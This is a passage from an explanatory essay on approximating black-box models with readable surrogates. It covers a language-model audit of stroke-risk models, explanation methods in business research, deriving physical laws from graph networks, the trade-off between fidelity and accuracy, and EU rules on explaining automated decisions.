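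GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and almost always listed it first. All three misses came from one model, in which the reversed effect was the smallest of the eight reversals. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so this amounts to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. A script that used no language model found all 24 flaws, but its writers knew the three kinds of flaw in advance and gave it a list of established risk factors.

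### True reports of unimportant effects

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 655 of them (60%) failed a check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. To pass, a reported step had to change the model's average prediction by at least 0.25 in log odds, and the check for subgroups used the same threshold.

In 412 of the 655 failures, the model behaved as reported on average, with an effect at least half as large as GPT-6 Astra had said, but the effect was below 0.25. Nearly all of these were steps in the boosted trees and the explainable boosting machines. A tree changes its prediction abruptly wherever it splits a feature, so a model built from trees has many small steps, and GPT-6 Astra reported a lot of them. The median size of the reported steps was 0.15, and about an eighth were below 0.05. Another 79 reports were true of at least 5% of patients but not of the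 average. Liu and Yang couldn't find the remaining 164 in the models at all, which is 15% of the reports they could check.

So most of the failed reports described something the model really did, though Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results and set no minimum size for a "smaller" effect. A hospital would still have to sort through the reports, since GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17 problems per run on models with no planted flaw.

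### Testing the relationships on later patients

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, such as two features that together raise the risk by more than their separate effects. Liu and Yang tested each one by adding it to a logistic regression on the later patients, alongside all 25 features. A relationship held if its effect was in the predicted direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

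For comparison, they ran the same test on three other lists. The first came from a regression scan, a program that searches the training patients' recorded outcomes without using a black box. The second contained the strongest interactions in the models, and the third contained random pairs of features. They also checked every relationship on the training patients to see whether the ones that passed would do better.

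| Source | Proposed | Held in later patients | Passed the check on training data | Of those, held in later patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 68 (11%) | 103 | 34 (33%) |
| Regression scan | 101 | 28 (28%) | 82 | 25 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 35 (10%) | 79 | 18 (23%) |
| Random pairs | 348 | 20 (6%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |

Among the relationships that passed the check on the training data, the two sources did about equally well. This is a fairer comparison than 11% against 28%, because the scan's shorter list held only its strongest candidates. GPT-6 Astra's list repeated relationships that it had found in several models. With each relationship counted once per outcome, 19 of its 66 held, compared with 22 of the scan's 79. Sixteen of these were the same, so going through the black boxes found three relationships that the scan missed, and missed six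 that the scan found.

Some of the relationships that failed may still be real, since about 7,600 patients may be too few to confirm a weak effect. But there was probably little to learn from the black boxes. Liu and Yang measured accuracy by the C statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who didn't. All eight clean models scored between 0.789 and 0.794, and none beat logistic regression. Lu and Lee advise interpreting data through a black box only when it predicts better than a simple model, which would have ruled out this use of the models. We can therefore learn little from the audit about what a surrogate can reveal when the black box does predict better.

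The study also covers only one language model and one dataset, and the planted flaws were large and of kinds the prompt had described. GPT-6 Astra may also have been trained on published results from the trial, which could have helped it propose relationships. A relationship that holds in later patients from the same trial may still not be causal.

### Explanations as evidence in business research

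Business researchers often infer facts about the world from explanations of a model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, 56 of them from leading journals, that made substantial use of LIME or of SHAP, the method that uses Shapley values. About 42.5% of the 181 treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. One used them to identify the smartphone features that customers prefer, and another to identify what makes hotel guests satisfied.

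Wang and colleagues tested how far such conclusions are justified by simulating datasets whose true relationships they had set themselves. They trained models on the data, explained the models with SHAP and LIME, and compared the explanations with the truth in two ways. Direction alignment measures whether changing a feature moves the real outcome in the direction the explanation implies. Strength alignment measures whether the explanation ranks the features' importance correctly. Both tests are lenient, since neither requires the explanation to get the size of an effect right.

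The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but their quality varied a lot. Reliable explanations required high predictive accuracy, but some explanations were badly wrong even when the model predicted accurately. The main cause of these errors was correlation between features.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose each hotel guest gives nearly the same score, $s$, for cleanliness and for service, and overall satisfaction is the sum of the two scores. Three models then predict satisfaction almost equally well:

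| Model | Prediction when both scores are $s$ | Apparent effect of better service |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness + service | $2s$ | Raises satisfaction |
| 2 × cleanliness | $2s$ | None |
| 3 × cleanliness − service | $2s$ | Lowers satisfaction |

An explanation could describe any of these models perfectly, but only the first model is right about the guests. Because the models' predictions all agree, comparing them would not reveal the problem, but comparing the explanations would.

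Wang and colleagues recommend training several models that are about equally accurate and checking whether their explanations agree. In the simulations, agreement between explanations was a good sign that they matched the truth, especially about strength. Agreement between predictions was much less informative. The check can still fail if all the models share a mistake. For example, if the hotel's records leave out price, every model may attribute price's effect to the same wrong feature. Wang and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to use explanations to propose hypotheses about data, and to confirm those hypotheses by other means.

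### Physical laws from the parts of a network

Inferring facts about the world from a model has worked much better in physics, where researchers have built some of what they already knew into the black box. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles that exert forces on one another, and trained a neural network to predict each particle's acceleration.

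They used a graph network, which has separate parts for separate steps. One part, $\phi^e$, takes the properties of two particles and computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up all the messages that reach a particle, and another part, $\phi^v$, converts the total into a prediction. With $v_i$ for the properties of particle $i$, its predicted acceleration is

$$\hat{a}_i = \phi^v\Bigl(v_i,\ \sum_{j \ne i} \phi^e(v_i, v_j)\Bigr)$$

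Newtonian mechanics has the same form. The forces on a particle from all the others add up, and the total divided by the particle's mass is its acceleration.

This structure wasn't enough alone. When each message could contain 100 numbers, the messages were almost unrelated to the forces. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the true force explained only 0.4% of the variation in the main message components. When Cranmer and colleagues allowed just two numbers per message, or penalised the network for large messages, the figure rose to 99%. A force in two dimensions takes two numbers to describe. If each message contains only two numbers, and the sum of the messages has to determine the acceleration, each message has to represent the force, perhaps rotated or rescaled.

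Cranmer and colleagues then fitted a formula to the messages by symbolic regression, a search for a formula that is both short and accurate. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, the search found

$$\phi^e_1 \approx \frac{m_2}{r^3}\,\bigl(0.021\,\Delta x - 0.077\,\Delta y\bigr)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the two particles along two of the axes, $r$ is the total distance between them and $m_2$ is the other particle's mass. The power is 3 instead of 2 because $\Delta x/r$ gives the direction of the force and $1/r^2$ gives its strength. The formula is a surrogate for one part of the network, and it is also the correct law.

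The method sometimes failed. For electrically charged particles in two dimensions, the network with two numbers per message learned the force quite well, but the network with the size penalty didn't learn it at all.

### Why the raw data were harder to search

If a researcher instead ran symbolic regression on the raw data, the search would have to find the formula for the force and the formula for combining forces at the same time, because the data contain only each particle's total acceleration, not the separate forces.

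If each of the two formulas has a billion candidates, there are $10^{18}$ combinations. The trained network supplies inputs and outputs for each part separately, so two searches of a billion candidates are enough. A computer that tried a million candidates a second would need about half an hour for these, compared with more than 30,000 years for the combined search. Real search programs don't try every candidate, but the difference is still very large. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) reports that symbolic regression fails on raw data of this kind, while formulas fitted to the network's messages recovered all four forces tested.

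Any information beyond what was in the data must have come from the network's designers, who assumed that particles affect one another in pairs and that the effects add up. They already had excellent reasons to believe this, so much of the evidence Sullivan asks for existed before anyone trained the network. Business researchers rarely know anything comparable about their customers.

### A formula that predicted better than its network

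Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem for which nobody knew the right formula. They used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. They trained a graph network to predict how much denser than average the matter is at each halo from information about nearby halos. The formula they extracted from the network had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. The extracted formula may be more accurate partly because it is more flexible, with seven adjustable constants instead of three.

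A second test is more persuasive. Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the procedure and got a formula of the same form. They then tested the network and the formula on the removed halos.

| | Average error on the halos used in training | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

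The formula fitted the training halos less well than the network did but predicted the new ones much better. A surrogate that copied the network perfectly would have made the same large errors. The formula could do better partly because it was so simple, and because Cranmer and colleagues had taken only its form from the network and refitted its constants to the simulated densities.

These data came from a simulation, so the formula describes real dark matter only if the simulation does. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, used laboratory measurements. They designed a network around the physics of dusty plasma, an ionised gas with suspended dust particles, and used it to infer the forces between particles from their recorded movements. They found unexpected features in the forces, which are non-reciprocal,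 meaning that two particles don't push on each other equally. The journal PNAS published the work in 2025 and later gave it a prize. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) calls it one of relatively few cases in which researchers have used AI to discover new physical laws.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

Symbolic regression can give very different results when the network has no such structure. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and fitted formulas to the forces it predicted.

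Newton's law had generated all the data, but the formulas looked nothing like it, and different parts of the data gave different formulas. The transformer also predicted forces poorly, so the second premise of the inference was true only of the orbits. A black box that predicts one quantity accurately may have learned nothing useful about the quantities that explain it. Similarly, Kepler could use ellipses to predict the planets' motion without knowing what kept them in orbit.

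### Getting by with less prior knowledge

Recent work tries to reduce how much researchers need to know before building the network. In Cranmer and colleagues' most direct approach, they had to know how many numbers are needed to describe a force. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer instead remove unneeded parts of the messages during training. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) limits messages to one or two numbers to filter out noise, on the assumption that the essential interactions are simple.

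Yao, Reuter and Xu (2026), in *Graph Symbolic Distillation*, used a search program to select how the network passes and combines messages. They applied the method to the electronic properties of a solar-cell material, the energy released when molecules dissolve in water, and the binding of molecules to metal surfaces. The most accurate formulas were too long to read. For metal surfaces, the best one had 1,912 terms, and cutting it to 801 raised the typical error from 0.23 to 0.27 electronvolts. Further pruning produced formulas short enough to interpret.

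For the solar-cell material, Yao and colleagues also gave their method the same table of expert-chosen features they had used for symbolic regression directly on the data. Both resulting formulas used the same crystal dimension and bond length. The formula fitted directly to the data added a second dimension and another bond length, while the formula from the network added only a different bond length. So at least one of the formulas is an unreliable guide to which features matter. Yao and colleagues present the relationships they found as hypotheses, and new experiments or calculations are needed to show which are true of the materials.

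## When to approximate a black box and when to replace it

Some people fit a simple model to a black box to understand the black box. Others use the black box only to find a good readable model. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, describes the first as extracting rules "for" neural networks and the second as extracting rules "using" neural networks, and argues that researchers had confused the two.

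Zhou's argument arose from a choice between fidelity and accuracy. Depending on its settings, an algorithm that Zhou had helped to design produced rules with either high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The usual criteria for judging extracted rules couldn't settle the choice because they included both qualities, along with consistency and readability.

### Why fidelity and accuracy conflict

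When the black box gets a case wrong, a surrogate cannot match both the black box and the correct answer. Repeating the error lowers the surrogate's accuracy, while predicting correctly lowers its fidelity because it then disagrees with the black box.

A surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same predictions as the black box, so it has exactly the same accuracy. Several researchers have extracted rules that were more accurate than the original network, and making those rules perfectly faithful would have made them less accurate.

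Some algebra shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose there are two classes, and the black box's error rate is $e$. Let $c$ be the share of all cases in which the surrogate corrects one of the black box's errors, and $d$ the share in which it makes a new error. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - c - d, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - e + c - d$$

Each black-box error that a surrogate corrects raises the surrogate's accuracy and lowers its fidelity by the same amount, while each new error lowers both. Suppose the black box is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, and the surrogate corrects six of those errors and makes two new ones. The surrogate's fidelity is 92% and its accuracy is 94%, four points higher than the black box's.

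That is useful to someone who plans to replace the black box but a problem for an auditor who wants to know where it fails, because the surrogate reproduces only four of its ten errors. In a real case, the formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted from a network trained on dark matter was much more accurate than the network on the densest halos, so anyone who used the formula to judge the network would have missed the network's worst failures.

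Zhou concludes that people should ignore fidelity when they want to replace a network and accuracy when they want to understand it. This is sound advice about what to aim for, but the two goals often conflict less than it suggests. If a black box is wrong in 5% of cases and a surrogate has 80% fidelity, the two disagree in 20% of cases, and in at least 15% of all cases the surrogate is wrong where the black box is right. Correcting those errors would improve both fidelity and accuracy.

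Zhou also says that rules more accurate than the network can't show how the network works. But perfectly faithful rules may not show this either, as in the tomato network example. High fidelity is enough only for an auditor who wants to know what the black box predicts.

### Agents that act over time

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, extends Zhou's argument to agents, programs that take a series of actions, each affecting the situation they face next. There is usually no list of correct actions to check an agent against, so its designers measure how much reward it collects over a run. A surrogate for an agent can have very high fidelity and still perform badly.

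Bewley and colleagues fitted decision trees to programs that drove simulated cars. The largest trees correctly predicted the programs' actions on unseen data more than 99.9% of the time, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bewley also cites a tree that other researchers fitted to an agent playing a Mario game. As the tree grew, its average reward levelled off about 30% below the agent's. Going from six levels of tests to seven doubled the tree's size without improving its play.

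Errors can accumulate when a surrogate takes control. If a tree chooses the wrong action once in 1,000 steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a run of 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

One error may put the car somewhere the original program rarely went. The tree had few examples to learn from there, so further errors become more likely. This explains how a tree with nearly perfect fidelity can crash, but not why the smaller trees crashed less.

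An agent's surrogate therefore has at least two fidelity scores, one for the situations the black box gets into and another for those the surrogate gets into. An auditor usually needs the first, perhaps with extra attention to dangerous situations such as near-collisions. The surrogate's driving ability doesn't matter to the auditor, because the surrogate shouldn't be used to drive. Bewley compares using it that way to fielding sports analytics software in a football match.

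Someone building a replacement should instead let it drive in a simulator, see where it fails, and query the black box about those situations. Once the replacement performs well enough, the builder can discard the black box, no matter how much the outputs of the two differ.

### Whether an equally accurate readable model exists

Replacing a black box is an easy decision if a readable model predicts just as well. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and offers the short rule list for predicting arrests as evidence. An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced it by searching for the rule list that minimises

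$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The algorithm has too many possible lists to try them all, so it uses theorems to discard most of them unexamined. It found the best list for the Florida data and proved it was the best in under a minute.

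COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its rates of true and false positives in Broward County are similar to those of the three-rule list. The extra factors create more chances for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

This comparison shows only that COMPAS was no more accurate. It doesn't test whether complicated models predict better, because COMPAS seems to be secret but not complicated.

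In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners ran a competition that is a better test. They told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well as black boxes on these data, and a readable additive model that Rudin helped to build won one of the prizes. Similarly, no black box among the audited stroke models was more accurate than logistic regression.

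Rudin's explanation is that limited data leaves many models about equally good. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 70%, for example, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the data can hardly distinguish between models a point apart. Rudin calls the nearly best models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that a simple one can approximate well, and that simple model will be nearly as accurate as the best.

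A large set of accurate models may not include a simple one, and even if it does, finding it may be hard. The argument that such a set probably includes a simple model is most plausible where outcomes are very uncertain, as with arrests and loan defaults.

Rudin also has a more practical argument. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms varied in performance by no more than 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these brought significant improvements that tests on a fixed dataset don't measure.

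Wang and Lin (2021) take the opposite view in *Hybrid Predictive Models*. They accept that readable models sometimes perform as well as black boxes, but say that readable models more often perform worse on complicated tasks, especially when users will accept only a few rules. Recent results on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, give this view some support.

Much of the recent progress comes from TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance, so it needs no tuning for each new dataset. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some readable structure inside it but describes its processing as opaque. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored an average of 0.854 on 49 classification datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.010 to 0.047. *TabPFN-3* (2026)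 ranks a newer version first on a benchmark, 82 Elo points ahead of the AutoGluon software. That lead means winning about 62% of comparisons, although the two scores' uncertainty ranges overlap.

Neither result comes from comparing TabPFN with a carefully built readable model, so they don't refute Rudin directly. But they do mean that a readable model that only matches boosted trees may now be less accurate than the best black box. TabPFN's advantage also seems to depend on the subject. In *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026), TabPFN came first of nine models on 42 of 54 datasets, but its lead was narrowest on behavioural and social data. Many of the high-stakes decisions that concern Rudin depend on predictions about human behaviour.

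*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable. It matched XGBoost on two datasets and was slightly less accurate on three others. It beat ordinary interpretable models on nearly all the datasets, including the two where it matched XGBoost. Designing a better interpretable model can therefore close the accuracy gap between ordinary interpretable models and black boxes, though a network whose features researchers have to interpret is harder to read than three rules.

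The case for replacement is weaker for images and text. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement for the US Senate, Rudin concedes that complex models do better at computer vision, speech recognition and language generation. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. Users can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine the prediction, but users can't follow how the deep network calculates the similarities. Rudin doesn't offer an understandable substitute for language generation.

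### Who is able to replace the model

A bank can replace its own credit model, but rejected applicants, journalists and outside auditors can't, however good the alternative. Journalists and auditors may therefore have to rely on surrogates. They can at least check what a surrogate implies if they can query the model, but not if they have only past records, as ProPublica did. An applicant often has even less information, perhaps a single refusal.

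Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove that a good interpretable model exists. But an organisation that prefers its black box could put little effort into building the interpretable model, so outsiders should be able to repeat the test.

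Some users can replace only part of a model. Wang and Lin propose a hybrid that first checks each case against a short list of rules. If a rule applies, it makes the prediction. Otherwise the black box does. The training procedure balances errors, the length of the rules and the share of cases they handle. It needs only the true outcomes and the black box's predictions for the same cases, so a hospital could build a hybrid around a vendor's model without seeing inside it.

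In a hybrid model, rules make some of the predictions themselves instead of approximating the black box. They therefore explain those predictions exactly, and fidelity doesn't matter. The black box still handles the remaining cases, which are likely to be the difficult ones, so a hybrid that explains 70% of its predictions may leave out the patients whose doctors most need an explanation.

### What happens if the explanation is wrong

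An engineer looking for bugs can tolerate a surrogate that is sometimes wrong, because if it points to a harmless feature, the engineer loses some time testing it. Rudin describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Rudin generally opposes explaining black boxes afterwards, but thinks such an explanation would have exposed this problem.

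A mistake in court is much more serious. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and the judge is supposed to consider it separately. ProPublica's regression included seriousness as a variable. A judge who mistook such a surrogate for the real formula might assume the score already reflected the charge's seriousness and fail to consider it. The defendant would then get the wrong decision, probably without anyone noticing.

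Reassuring explanations deserve more suspicion than alarming ones because they give an auditor nothing obvious to test. An auditor with access to the black box can check a surrogate's suggestion that the model uses race, but many people will stop looking if the surrogate shows nothing objectionable. The law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment trusted an objectionable model when its surrogate left out race and gender. Auditors can use surrogates to find possible faults, but they shouldn't certify a model because its surrogate looks acceptable.

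Higher stakes also justify more effort to replace a black box. Building a good readable model takes expertise and often a lot of computing time, and many organisations lack people who can do it. Rudin argues that the effort is still worthwhile for high-stakes decisions because using a flawed model would be worse. It may not be worthwhile for a system that recommends films.

### What the law requires of an explanation

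The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rudin objected that it was unclear whether this information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's highest court has since answered part of that question.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU in case C-203/22, concerned a customer, CK, who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

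The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. But a national court might accept an account of how much different personal data would have changed the result. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the one it had described to CK, it also had to explain how it reached the actual result.

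The judgment doesn't mention surrogates, but its wording suggests when one would be acceptable. A company has to simplify its explanation, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out a surrogate that relies on features the real model doesn't use, however closely it reproduces the score. The company can query its own model to see how different data would have changed the result. It might use a surrogate to decide which changes to try, or to summarise what it found, but it should check every statement to the customer against the real model.

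A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that always refuse access when a trade secret is involved. The right to an explanation can apply to a credit agency even if another company makes the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, explains that under a 2023 ruling, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

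Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right. They can ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system in a decision about them to explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may matter most when a human makes the decision with a system's help. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but fraud detection is not.

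Article 86 may have little practical effect for some time. Most of the Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the rules for classifying the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then, because it applies only to high-risk systems. Systems in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that this exemption encourages companies to release systems before the deadline.

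The wording of Article 86 leaves more room for surrogates than the 2025 judgment, since it requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision and doesn't mention the procedure the system actually applied. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. A surrogate that cites the wrong feature would fail that test, because an applicant might spend months disputing a late payment that had no effect on the result.

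### A hospital, a credit agency and a language model

A hospital wants to predict which critically ill patients will have seizures. Rudin's laboratory has already worked with neurologists to develop a readable score for this, called 2HELPS2B. Doctors add up points for patterns in recordings of the patient's brain activity, then look up the risk for that total in a table. Rudin says the score is as accurate as any black box anyone could build from the same data. Because she helped develop it, the hospital should test both the score and a good black box on its own later patients.

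If the readable score and the black box perform about equally well, the hospital should use the score, because doctors can see when a patient has a problem that it ignores. If the hospital needs a new score and has few recorded outcomes, it could fit one to a black box's predictions, as long as it tests the score against real outcomes. But if the black box correctly identifies 15 more seizures in every 1,000 patients than the score does, replacing it would harm some patients. The hospital might then use a hybrid, or keep the black box and give a surrogate to the engineers who maintain it.

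A proprietary credit score is different because the people who most want an explanation can't replace it. The FICO results suggest that a readable model might be about as accurate, so a lender or regulator has good reason to ask for one. Meanwhile, the credit agency should explain a refusal by querying the real model, such as by checking whether the applicant would have passed with less debt. An outside auditor can fit a surrogate to the scores of real applicants, test it with new queries, and report it as a summary of the agency's predictions. To judge whether the scores are fair or correct, the auditor also needs recorded outcomes. A data protection authority that can demand the model doesn't need to guess its contents from a surrogate.

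Nobody has a readable model that does everything a large language model does. A short surrogate is also unlikely to cover all of the language model's behaviour, because its inputs and outputs are so varied. An outside auditor will usually learn more by asking a narrow question, such as whether changing the name on a job application changes the model's recommendation. Direct queries can answer that without a surrogate. If the model works as an agent, the auditor should also test it over complete tasks, since small differences can accumulate, as they did for the driving programs.

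A company that uses a language model for one narrow task may still be able to replace it for that task. Suppose a bank uses one to approve or refuse loans. The bank could vary the facts in an application and report which changes reverse the decision, but it would also have to check that the decision doesn't depend on irrelevant wording. A readable credit model would be much easier to explain, and the FICO results suggest that the bank would lose little accuracy by using one. The bank could still use the language model to draft letters to applicants.
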